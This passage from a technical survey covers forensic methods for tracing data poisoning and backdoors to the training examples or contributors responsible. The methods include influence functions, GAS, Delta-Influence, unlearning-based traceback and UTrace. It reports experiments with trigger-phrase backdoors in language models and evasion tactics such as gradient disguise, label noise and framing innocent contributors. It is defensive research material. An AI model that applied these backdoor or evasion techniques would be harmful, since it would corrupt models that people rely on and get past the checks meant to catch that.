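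In the example with the weak trigger, the spectral score ranked the poisoned photograph at (0, 1) last. If a triggered photograph of Bob also has the feature vector (0, 1), a query with that photograph ranks the poisoned photograph first, at a distance of 0, while the clean photographs are at a distance of 1.41.

A different photograph of Bob can give the opposite result. If it was taken in stronger light, its feature vector might be (2, 1). After scaling to length 1, this vector is 1.05 from the poisoned photograph but 0.46 from the two clean ones at (1, 0). The query then returns photographs with similar lighting.

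An investigator who also has the same photograph without the trigger can reduce this problem by subtracting its feature vector, (2, 0), from (2, 1). The difference, (0, 1), represents the trigger alone. Ranking the stored vectors by their dot product with this difference puts the poisoned photograph first again. This probably works less well for a source-specific trigger, whose effect depends on who is in the picture.

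The attacks by Qi and colleagues leave some difference between poisoned and clean examples in feature space. The researchers could still see it when they used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to draw the best boundary between the two groups. A query might exploit this difference, but would do no better than a random choice if the groups overlapped completely. Their table covers only screening methods, so it doesn't show how well a query would work.

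An investigator may also fail to recognise clean-label poison even when a query returns it. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned examples with altered images and correct labels. Comparing a suspect image with the original, if it still exists, could reveal the change.

Once the investigator has confirmed a few poisoned examples, a method like SAGE can use them to search for more, including those that lie among clean examples in the suspect model's feature space. This works only if the remaining poisoned examples resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though this might make the attack less effective, and Han and colleagues have not yet tested SAGE against such an attack.

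## Measuring an example's influence instead of its resemblance

A training example can resemble a mispredicted input without having caused the mistake, so influence methods try to estimate the example's effect on the prediction directly. An example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the example had not been in the training data.

An investigator could measure a training example's influence by retraining the model without it. Suppose the recogniser labels a triggered photograph of Bob "Alice", and the loss is 0.05 when "Alice" is treated as the correct label. If a model trained without one suspect photograph gives a loss of 0.08, that photograph's influence is 0.03, which means it made the mistake more likely. A negative influence would mean it made the mistake less likely. Testing every training image in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 rounds of training, and a new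 set of random starting weights could change the loss more than removing one photograph does. Influence methods therefore work from a single training run.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Both of the standard methods use gradients. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change with each of the model's weights. Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula as

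influence of example i on input x ≈ (1/n) g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here n is the number of training examples, and g(x) and g(i) are the gradients of the input and the example in the finished model. The input's gradient uses the predicted label, not the correct one. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces an example's influence in directions where the loss rises quickly.

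Suppose a model has one weight, the two gradients are −3 and −2, H is 4 and n is 1,000. The influence is (−3)(−2) / (4 × 1,000) = 0.0015, so removing the example would raise the loss on the wrong answer by about 0.0015.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Even when Yolcu and colleagues used only the last layer and a fast approximation, explaining one prediction took about 13 minutes.

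TracIn avoids H by following the training run. It adds up how much each step on an example lowered the loss on the mispredicted input:

TracIn = Σ_t (η_t / b) g_t(i) · g_t(x)

The sum covers every training step t whose batch included example i. The step size is η_t, the batch size is b, and both gradients use the weights from just before the step. The formula follows because a step on example i changes the weights by −(η_t / b) g_t(i), which lowers the loss on x by about (η_t / b) g_t(i) · g_t(x).

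In practice, developers save the weights at a few checkpoints during training. One version of TracIn calculates the product for every training example at each checkpoint, regardless of which batches included it. Hammoudeh and Lowd got better results with this version. In the original version, two identical photographs can get very different scores because one was used earlier in training.

### What the fingerprint leaves out

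The gradient of the last layer shows how these methods relate to fingerprints. Let h be an example's feature vector, p its list of class probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss changes with the score of class k at the rate p_k − y_k, and that score changes with its m-th weight at the rate h_m. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient for one weight, and the gradient for the whole layer is

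(p − y) hᵀ

For a second example with p′, y′ and h′, the product of the two gradients is

Σ_k Σ_m (p_k − y_k) h_m (p′_k − y′_k) h′_m = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] × (h · h′)

The first factor compares the model's errors on the two examples, and the second compares their feature vectors. A fingerprint made from the feature vector keeps the second factor, apart from scaling, but drops the first, which reflects how much the model was still learning from the example. The first factor also has a sign, which distance lacks. It is positive when the two examples have the same label and usually negative when their labels differ.

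But the first factor can also mislead. Suppose the model has learned a poisoned photograph so well that its error is only 0.01, and the photograph's similarity to the mispredicted input is 0.9. An unrelated clean photograph has an error of 0.5, because the model finds it difficult, and a similarity of 0.2. If we leave out the input's own error, which affects both products alike, the scores are:

| Photograph | Error | Similarity | Error × similarity |
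|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned, well learned | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Clean, difficult | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A fingerprint query would rank the poisoned photograph first, but the gradient product ranks it far below the clean one. The poisoned photograph had most of its effect on the model early in training, when the model's error on it was large.

TracIn includes that period, but the poisoned photograph may still not rank first. Suppose there are ten checkpoints with equal step sizes, the similarities stay the same, and the poisoned photograph's error is 0.9 at the first checkpoint and 0.01 at the other nine. Its total is 0.891. The difficult photograph, with an error of 0.5 throughout, totals 1.0 and still ranks first.

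A mislabelled photograph that the model hasn't memorised keeps a large error, so the first factor helps to find it. Yolcu and colleagues scored how well methods found randomly changed labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Influence functions scored 0.991 on handwritten digits and 0.907 on CIFAR-10. But in the test with a constant mark on some examples of one class, they never ranked a marked example first, while a random choice would have done so 3% of the time.

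The error factor can't fully explain this failure, because representer points also multiply similarity by an error, yet they ranked a marked example first every time on the digits and 59.7% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to tell frogs from airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 zeros clearly caused the error.

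None of the four influence methods tested consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs first. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to scale every gradient to length 1, which they call renormalisation. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives a score called GAS:

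GAS = Σ_t (η_t / b) · g_t(i) · g_t(x) / (‖g_t(i)‖ ‖g_t(x)‖)

The sum now covers the checkpoints, and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. In the example with ten checkpoints, if the errors all point the same way and the similarities are cosines, the poisoned photograph's score is proportional to 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the clean one's to 10 × 0.2 = 2. On the frogs and airplanes, renormalisation raised the AUPRC of the existing methods by up to 25 times, and every renormalised version consistently ranked five zeros first.

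One of those versions, renormalised representer points, is close to a fingerprint query. Representer points multiply the dot product of two feature vectors by the derivative of the training example's loss with respect to its labelled class's score. Renormalisation keeps only the derivative's sign. With the usual loss, the derivative is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. This is always negative, so the renormalised ranking depends only on the feature vectors. The renormalised version did better than the original, which supports leaving out the size of the error. GAS, which uses gradients from the whole network throughout training, did better still.

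The researchers then tested GAS on four attacks. For one mispredicted input at a time, they removed the training examples with unusually high scores, retrained the model, and repeated this until the mistake disappeared:

| Attack | Success before removal | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spoken digits with a burst of noise | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs with a trigger | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
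| Text, no trigger | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, clean-label, no trigger | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The text attack mixed 50 poisoned examples into more than 67,000 clean ones. GAS removed nearly all 50, along with about 13 clean examples, for a precision of roughly 80%.

The procedure always corrects the input it starts from, because it runs until it does, so other triggered inputs are a better test. On those inputs, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photographs with a trigger.

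GAS can also help find suspicious predictions that no user has reported. The target of an attack has a group of training examples with exceptionally high influence, while most inputs have none. When Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked inputs this way, the target of the clean-label attack came first about three times out of four.

In another test, an attacker altered the clean-label images to reduce their GAS scores. The AUPRC for finding the poison fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But the attacker had to approximate GAS with a few surrogate models, and one with more computing power might do better. The method may also fail if there are very few poisoned examples, or so many that they no longer look unusual.

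### Using gradients from every layer

A feature-vector fingerprint also leaves out the gradients of all earlier layers. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared examples by the gradients of their class scores instead of their loss. This removes the error factor, so the last layer contributes the dot product of the feature vectors, and the earlier layers add further terms.

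They put a yellow square on a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images and relabelled those images. For each test image, with or without the square, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if three of the five were poisoned. Comparing gradients from the whole network gave a precision of 99.99% and a recall of 100%. Combining feature vectors from several layers did almost as well, with a precision of 99.71%.

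Engel and colleagues report a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61% for the final feature vector alone. These figures can't both be right, because the clean and triggered test sets were the same size. With that recall, precision would be about 34% even if the method had flagged every clean image. The two numbers may have been swapped, but the final feature vector did badly either way.

In Tailor and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, described earlier, feature vectors did far better than gradient methods, but the gradient methods estimated a training example's effect on the prediction rather than similarity. An investigator can't assume either approach will work on a new model without testing it.

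### Delta-Influence

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measure how altering the mispredicted input changes each training example's influence on it. They first calculate the influences using EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of influence functions. They then give the input a random label, apply an ordinary image alteration such as blurring, rotation or a colour change, and calculate the influences again. They repeat this with several alterations.

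A poisoned example's influence should drop sharply in every trial, because the wrong answer and the intact trigger are both gone. The method flags an example if its influence drops by more than a set amount in all but a few trials. Suppose there are five trials, the threshold is a drop of 5, and one exception is allowed. An example with drops of 40, 31, 3, 52 and 28 is flagged, while one with drops of 12, 0, 7, 1 and 2 is not.

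The last-layer formula suggests why the new label matters. If the input's label changes from "Alice" to "Carol" and the image stays the same, its gradient product with an example labelled "Alice" changes by

−(1 − p_Alice + p_Carol) × (h · h′)

where the probabilities are those of the training example. This is a drop whenever the feature vectors have a positive dot product. For examples labelled "Carol", the product rises instead. Changing the label therefore singles out examples of the predicted class that resemble the input, much like CalTrain's query, but clean photographs of Alice may drop too.

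The experiments fit this explanation. In a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-100, changing only the label found 99.1% of the poisoned examples with 3.1% precision. Changing only the image found 50.6% with 7.6% precision. Changing both found 96.9% with 37.3% precision.

The full comparison with plain influence scores from EK-FAC was:

| Data and attack | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
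|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, faint trigger over the whole image | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, *BadNets* | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, faint trigger over the whole image | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, *Witches' Brew* | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, *BadNets* | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

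After retraining without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. Plain influence scores and activation clustering each did so in three. Accuracy on clean images hardly fell, but the method flags far too many clean images to justify accusing contributors. In the CIFAR-100 test with the faint trigger, it flagged about 4,300 images to find 125 poisoned ones. Li and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on validation data, which an investigator facing an unknown attack may not have.

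The *Witches' Brew* result on CIFAR-10 shows that low recall doesn't always matter. The method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, but removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 403 poisoned images instead left the attack working every time, so it apparently depended on only a few images.

Reporting more mistakes can raise precision. In a *BadNets* attack on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, precision was 49.0% with one triggered input, 66.7% with five and 67.2% with ten. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead is less reliable. In the *Witches' Brew* attack on CIFAR-10, this approach found 8.4% of the poison and left the attack fully effective, although it worked on CIFAR-100.

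### Different methods answer different questions

Influence methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers usually blame inaccurate approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a different group, argue that the methods are often estimating different things. Each method implies a choice of what to measure, how to change the data and how the model would respond:

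| Method | What it measures | Imagined change | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output for the input | Push up the example's output, whatever its label | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the input | Give the example more weight | One step |
| TracIn | Loss on the input | Give the example more weight | Effects added up over training |
| Influence function | Loss on the input | Give the example very slightly more weight | Move to the nearby new optimum |
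| Retraining without the example | Any chosen behaviour | Remove the example | Full retraining |

To separate the two explanations, they used a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single lowest point, so they could calculate the effects very accurately. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by the effect of one training step had a τ of only 0.043 with the ranking by influence functions. Two single-step rankings, one based on the loss and the other on the predicted class's score, had a τ of 0.408. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

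The researchers next looked for wrong labels. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had randomly changed labels, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 verified ones. The AUPRC was:

| Method | Measuring loss | Measuring the correct class's score | Measuring its lead over the next class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
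| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence functions | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Feature similarity reached only 0.216, barely above the 0.198 of a random ranking. Retraining without the top 10% of TracIn's best ranking raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points, while retraining without the top 10% by feature similarity lowered it by 2.70. Restoring the training example's error to the similarity score raised its AUPRC from 0.218 to 0.337, as the last-layer formula would suggest. But the experiment compared images with the average verified image of each class instead of starting from a misprediction, so it didn't test a fingerprint query.

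### A backdoor in three language models

Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor in language models by fine-tuning them on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a question marked "Review Set", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 examples had the same kind of trigger in a "Practice Set", with the correct answer. A method therefore had to find the combination of trigger and context, not just the trigger. A random ranking has an AUPRC of 0.105, and the methods scored:

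| Model | Attack success | Feature similarity | TracIn, loss on the whole response | TracIn, score of the answer | Best of three other gradient methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.492 | 0.481 | 0.872 | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.855 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.626 | 0.115 | 0.464 | 0.450 |

On Llama, feature similarity scored 0.626, better than every gradient method. But its results varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.243, so another run could give a quite different score.

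TracIn did much better when it measured the score of the answer. Each response contains a long explanation followed by a short answer. The attack changes only the answer, so averaging the loss over the whole response dilutes the attack's effect.

For each method, the researchers removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained Qwen. TracIn's best version found 84.3% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing exactly the poisoned examples. The other three gradient methods, GradSim, TRAK and LESS, found about 10% to 24% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still worked about 80% of the time in all but one version.

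Feature similarity found 48.7% of the poisoned examples on Qwen, but its top 500 also included about 106 of the harmless examples with a trigger, twice as many as random selection would include. The top 500 from TracIn's best version included fewer than one of these harmless examples on average.

In a separate test with wrong answers but no trigger, Li and colleagues restored both error terms in the last-layer formula, the input's and the training example's. This raised the AUPRC of feature similarity on Qwen from 0.100 to as much as 0.984. Restoring only one term mostly lowered the score. They did not try this on the backdoor.

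The input mattered as much as the method. With the trigger removed from the questions, no method's AUPRC on Qwen exceeded 0.309, and feature similarity's score fell from 0.492 to 0.075, below a random ranking. An investigator therefore needs the exact input that produced the mistake, because a cleaned-up or paraphrased copy may no longer contain the trigger.

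## Tracing by removing groups of examples and replaying the error

Influence methods score training examples one at a time, but poisoned examples work as a group, so removing one may not change the model's error. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, therefore remove large groups of examples and check whether the model still makes the error. They published the final version as *Poison Forensics* in 2022.

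### The method step by step

The investigator starts with the model, all of its training data and the exact input it got wrong. The first step is to describe every training example by a gradient of the last layer. An ordinary gradient uses the example's own label. This one uses a "no knowledge" label, which gives every class the same probability, so it shows how the last layer's weights would have to change to make the model undecided about the example. By the formula for the last layer given earlier, the gradient is

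(p − u) hᵀ

where h is the example's feature vector, p is its list of class probabilities, and u contains 1/C for each of the C classes.

This avoids a problem that influence functions have with well-learned poison. When a ten-class model gives a poisoned photograph's label a probability of 0.99, the error in the ordinary gradient is only 0.01. The "no knowledge" label gives that class a probability of 0.1, so the error is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 and the gradient stays large.

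K-means then splits the examples into two groups by their gradients. To unlearn one of the groups, D₁, the investigator fine-tunes a copy of the model to make this sum small:

Σ_{i in D₁} ℓ(F(x_i), no knowledge) + Σ_{i not in D₁} ℓ(F(x_i), y_i)

Here ℓ is the loss, and x_i is a training example with label y_i. The first term makes the model uncertain about the group, and the second preserves its answers on the rest of the training data.

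Next, the investigator replays the misprediction. If x is the mispredicted input and y the wrong answer, the test is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where F is the original model and F⁻ the copy that has unlearned the group. If the inequality holds, the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, and the investigator clears the group. K-means then splits the remaining examples, and the process repeats until the investigator can't clear any more. The examples left over are the suspects.

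For a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues measured these average losses on the wrong answer:

| Model | Loss | Corresponding probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.09 | 91% |
| After unlearning an innocent group | 0.02 | 98% |
| After unlearning a poisoned group | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Without the innocent group, the model was more confident in the wrong answer, probably because it had fewer examples from which to learn the right one. Tracing this attack took about three rounds on average.

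### What a cleared group can still contain

In 2021, Shan and colleagues wrote that a group that passes the test contains none of the poison responsible for the error. In the 2022 version, they wrote only that the group is "less responsible" than the rest of the data. The weaker wording matches their proof that removing a group that passes the test leaves data with at least as high a share of poison as before.

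Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, and k-means produces a group of 4,000 that includes 100 of them. Removing this group leaves 900 poisoned examples among 6,000, which raises the poisoned share from 10% to 15%. The model may then become more confident in the wrong answer, which would lead the investigator to clear the whole group, including its 100 poisoned examples.

Shan and colleagues must have cleared a few poisoned examples, although they report that the groups they cleared always contained only clean data. Their recall was below 100%, and a poisoned example can be missed only if its group is cleared.

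### Results

They tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 mispredictions for each:

| Attack and data | Poisoned share of the data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *BadNets*, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| *BadNets*, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojaning Attack, VGG-Face | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses as trigger, faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
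| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| *Witches' Brew*, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| *Witches' Brew*, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label trigger, malware | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The last five attacks are clean-label. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target input with altered images in feature space, much like *Poison Frogs!*

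In the Trojaning Attack, Liu and colleagues retrained a finished model using a computed trigger. Shan and colleagues instead put the computed trigger into the training data, as a malicious contributor would. It worked 99.8% of the time, so a computed trigger can also work in ordinary poisoning.

The nearly perfect traceback result for this attack came from an easy test. A tenth of the training data was poisoned, and all the poisoned photographs were labelled with the name of one person out of 2,622. More than 99% of the photographs under that name were therefore poisoned. An investigator who flagged every photograph with the predicted label would have achieved precision above 99% and recall of 100%. The same shortcut would have given a precision of about 99% for *BadNets* on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

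The CIFAR-10 results are much better evidence. Flagging the whole predicted class would have given a precision of about 50% for BadNets, 10% for Witches' Brew and 0.1% for Bullseye Polytope, which used only five poisoned images.

Many of the poisoned examples that the method missed had little effect on the model. In the attack with real glasses, retraining without the missed examples reduced the attack success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned examples. For Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, letting the attacker make larger changes to the images raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 97.6% and the method's recall from 94.9% to 99.4%.

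Influence functions did much worse. On the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, their precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Shan and colleagues also adapted four existing defences for traceback. Spectral signatures reached a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 89.8% on the Trojaning Attack, but only 2.1% and 15.1% on the malware attack. Deep k-NN, which compares labels with those of nearby examples in feature space, had a precision of 36.1% and a recall of 74.3% on Bullseye Polytope with CIFAR-10. They call this similar to random guessing, although a random choice from the whole dataset would have a precision of 0.01%. They did not test a nearest-neighbour query that starts from the misprediction, so their results don't show how fingerprinting would compare.

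### Mistakes that nobody planted

Unlike a fingerprint query, the replay test can sometimes show that there is no poisoning to trace. Shan and colleagues expect an ordinary mistake to depend on the training data as a whole, so unlearning either of the first two groups should disturb it. If the investigator can't rule out either group in the first round, they treat the mistake as unrelated to poisoning and stop.

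The researchers tested the method on 2,000 inputs altered by evasion attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes, and it never classified any of them as poisoning. However, the first round would end the same way for a poisoning attack if k-means put some of the poison in each group. An attacker who managed to arrange this could make the attack look like an ordinary mistake.

### Attempts to defeat the method

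Shan and colleagues tried four countermeasures, giving the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and the traceback method:

- **Disguise:** The attacker alters the poisoned examples to bring their gradients closer to those of clean ones. In the Trojaning Attack, this reduced precision to 95.9% and recall to 96.7%, but the trigger then worked only 28.3% of the time. When the gradients were closer still, it stopped working.
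- **Filling the gap:** The attacker adds altered clean examples whose gradients lie between the two groups. With 10,000 of these, precision fell to 94.1%, and the trigger worked 21.0% of the time.
- **Splitting the poison:** The attacker tries to make the poison form two separate clusters. The trigger still worked at least 97% of the time, but the clusters stayed close together, and precision and recall remained at about 97% or more.
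- **Two triggers:** The attacker plants two triggers with the same target class and puts both on the final input. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4%.

The paper's overview puts the largest drop in precision or recall at under 4%, but filling the gap lowered precision by 5.7 percentage points.

The researchers also tried a source-specific trigger, which makes poisoned and clean examples hard to tell apart by their feature vectors. Precision and recall fell by less than 4%. The researchers suggest that gradients describe an example's effect on the model better than activations do. The formula (p − u)hᵀ only partly supports this, because if the model is equally sure of two examples with the same label, p is the same for both, and their gradients differ only as much as their feature vectors.

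### When several contributors share the poison

To find the guilty contributor, an investigator could skip the clustering and unlearn one contributor's data at a time, as a system called Camel does. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can defeat this method.

They analyse a simplified case in which no clean input contains the trigger. Let q be the share of triggered training examples that carry the attacker's label, and let s be the share of all the poison that came from the contributor under test. Unlearning replaces that contributor's labels with "no knowledge", so the probability of the attacker's answer changes from q to

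(1 − s) q + s/C

If q is 1, there are ten classes, and four contributors each supplied a quarter of the poison, unlearning one of them reduces the probability from 100% to 77.5% and raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. Unlearning an innocent contributor leaves the loss at 0, so the loss can still be used to tell guilty contributors from innocent ones.

Suppose the attacker gives only 20% of the triggered examples the target label and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The attack can still work, because each of the other classes gets only 8.9%. But unlearning one guilty contributor now lowers the target label's probability only from 20% to 17.5% and raises the loss only from 1.61 to 1.74. Random variation between fine-tuning runs could hide such a small difference.

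A second attack makes innocent contributors look guilty. The trigger makes the model label each class as a different one, such as cats as deer and deer as ships, so the attack works only if the model recognises the original object. Unlearning clean data makes the model worse at recognising objects, which can stop the attack and cast suspicion on whoever supplied that data.

Retraining from scratch would not solve the problem. Rose and colleagues prove that if some model fits both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, then training on a mixture of the two, in any proportion, leads to the same set of best models. This is because any model outside that set does worse on at least one kind of data.

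If two hospitals supply identical poisoned scans, retraining without one hospital's data leaves the other's poison in place. The mistake persists whichever hospital is removed, so both appear innocent. The theorem assumes that training always finds a best possible model. In practice, halving the poison may weaken an attack, but the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a small amount can be enough for it to succeed.

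Approximate unlearning does somewhat better here because it trains the model to make uncertain predictions when the trigger is present. In the example with four contributors and no label noise, it raised the loss by 0.25, whereas perfect retraining would not have raised it.

These results apply less directly to Shan and colleagues' method. Clustering can put the poison from all the contributors into one group before any unlearning, and Rose and colleagues did not test clustering against their attacks. But label noise might weaken the clustering too. If the model gives the target class a probability of only 20%, the entry for that class in p − u is 0.1 instead of 0.89, and the poisoned examples may be grouped with other examples that are hard to classify.

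### Scoring contributors without reading their data

UTrace uses GAS, the renormalised influence score, instead of unlearning. GAS compares the directions of two gradients at several checkpoints. A poisoned example's score doesn't depend on whether another contributor has supplied a copy, so adding copies can't hide the poisoned examples.

A contributor's score is the average of its k highest example scores. Suppose a contributor supplies 5,000 images, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0. With k = 32, the contributor's score is 0.9, whereas the average over all its images is 0.009.

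Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for secure multi-party computation, in which contributors split each number into random-looking shares and send each share to a different server. To hide the number 7, a hospital might send 23 to one server and −16 to another. The servers can train a model and calculate the scores by exchanging messages, without any of them seeing the original data. They reveal only the contributors' ranking, because scores for individual examples could expose private information.

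The servers save compressed gradients during training, so contributors can delete their data afterwards. To compress a gradient g, the servers multiply it by a matrix G of random numbers that has far fewer rows than g has entries. If the random numbers are suitably scaled, the dot product (Gu) · (Gv) equals u · v on average for any two gradients u and v. On CIFAR-10, the servers kept 64 numbers per image at each of 50 checkpoints.

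In the main tests, ten contributors supplied the data. The results with four guilty contributors were as follows, where a ranking score of 1 is perfect and a random order averages about 0.53:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ranking, unlearning | Ranking, UTrace | Guilty accused, unlearning | Guilty accused, UTrace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *BadNets* | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 95.5% |
| *BadNets* with label noise | 0.535 | 0.998 | 0% | 95.3% |
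| *BadNets*, every class changed | 0.917 | 1.000 | 18.7% | 78.3% |
| Both changes combined | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| *Witches' Brew* (clean-label) | 0.840 | 0.910 | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 0.981 | 0.898 | 9.4% | 0.2% |

The accusation threshold is meant to falsely accuse 0.1% of innocent contributors. For *BadNets* with one guilty contributor, the false accusation rate was 2.47% with unlearning and 0.02% with UTrace.

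Both methods failed against clean-label attacks at this threshold. Even with only one guilty contributor, UTrace identified it in half of the *Witches' Brew* attacks and 35.3% of the Sleeper Agent attacks. Unlearning did better on Sleeper Agent, at 79.4%, and ranked contributors perfectly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

Rose and colleagues found that the best value of k depends on the attack, which an investigator won't know in advance. For *BadNets* with four guilty contributors, raising k from 32 to 64 reduced the share accused from nearly 100% to under 40%.

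### Later tests and other uses of unlearning

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested the method of Shan and colleagues on models that complete program code, and it did poorly. They fine-tuned the models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, the method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. In its best case, it found about 17 of the 20 but also flagged 217 clean files, a precision of roughly 7%. The researchers say it did poorly because the poisoned code is made to look harmless and doesn't form a separate cluster. The method was also designed for classifiers, which give one answer per input, whereas a code model predicts a long sequence.

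Unlearning has had more success in tracing which part of the training data shaped an image generator's output. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CIFAR-10 and made ten copies, each with a different class unlearned. They then estimated how much less likely each copy was than the original model to produce a given picture. The class whose removal reduced the likelihood most counts as the most influential.

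They checked the results by retraining the generator without each class in turn. Across 2,048 generated pictures, unlearning picked the same most influential class as retraining 72.7% of the time, and similarity between feature vectors from a separate network did so 66.2% of the time. Unlearning took about two hours, retraining took 208 hours, and similarity took less than a minute. With a different unlearning method, agreement with retraining fell to 61.9%, lower than for similarity. The experiment involved no poisoning, so it doesn't show which approach would find a trojan more reliably.

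The reverse approach is to unlearn the generated picture and see which training examples the model then handles worse. This takes one round of unlearning per picture, however many groups there are. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) adds a limit on how much each step changes the model and a rule for when to stop. In Murata and colleagues' test on 16 artistic styles, an earlier version of the approach identified the same main style as retraining 4.7% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would.

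### Costs and evidence

The three ways of tracing a misprediction make different demands:

| | Fingerprint query | Removing groups | UTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after training | One vector, label, source and hash per example | The model and all the training data | Compressed gradients and saved copies of the model |
| Numbers stored per CIFAR-10 image | 10 | The image itself | 3,200 |
| Time per misprediction | A fraction of a second | 11 minutes (CIFAR-10) to 209 minutes (VGG-Face) | 44 seconds to about 6 hours (CIFAR-10) |
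| Result | Training examples that resemble the input | A group whose removal weakens the wrong answer | A ranking of contributors |

At four bytes per number, the fingerprints for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take up 2 megabytes, while UTrace's gradients take up 640 megabytes. UTrace's time depends mainly on the connection between the servers and on whether the protocol has to withstand servers that deviate from it. Preparing the gradients took far longer: 374 hours when all servers were assumed to follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours when some might not. Camel needed about twice as long.

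Removing groups of examples would be hard to do while keeping CalTrain's promise of confidentiality. For every misprediction, all the contributors would have to supply their training data again, or the server would have to keep the data encrypted and fine-tune the model inside an enclave. With a fingerprint query, contributors have to supply only the few files that the query identifies.

Unlike resemblance, replaying the error shows that the wrong answer depends on a group of examples, at least as far as unlearning imitates real removal. It doesn't show that every example in the group contributed. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might construct a misprediction that leads investigators to an innocent contributor. They recommend keeping reliable records of where the data came from and having a person check the result before anyone acts on it. UTrace gives that person less to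 check, because it ranks contributors without identifying suspicious files.

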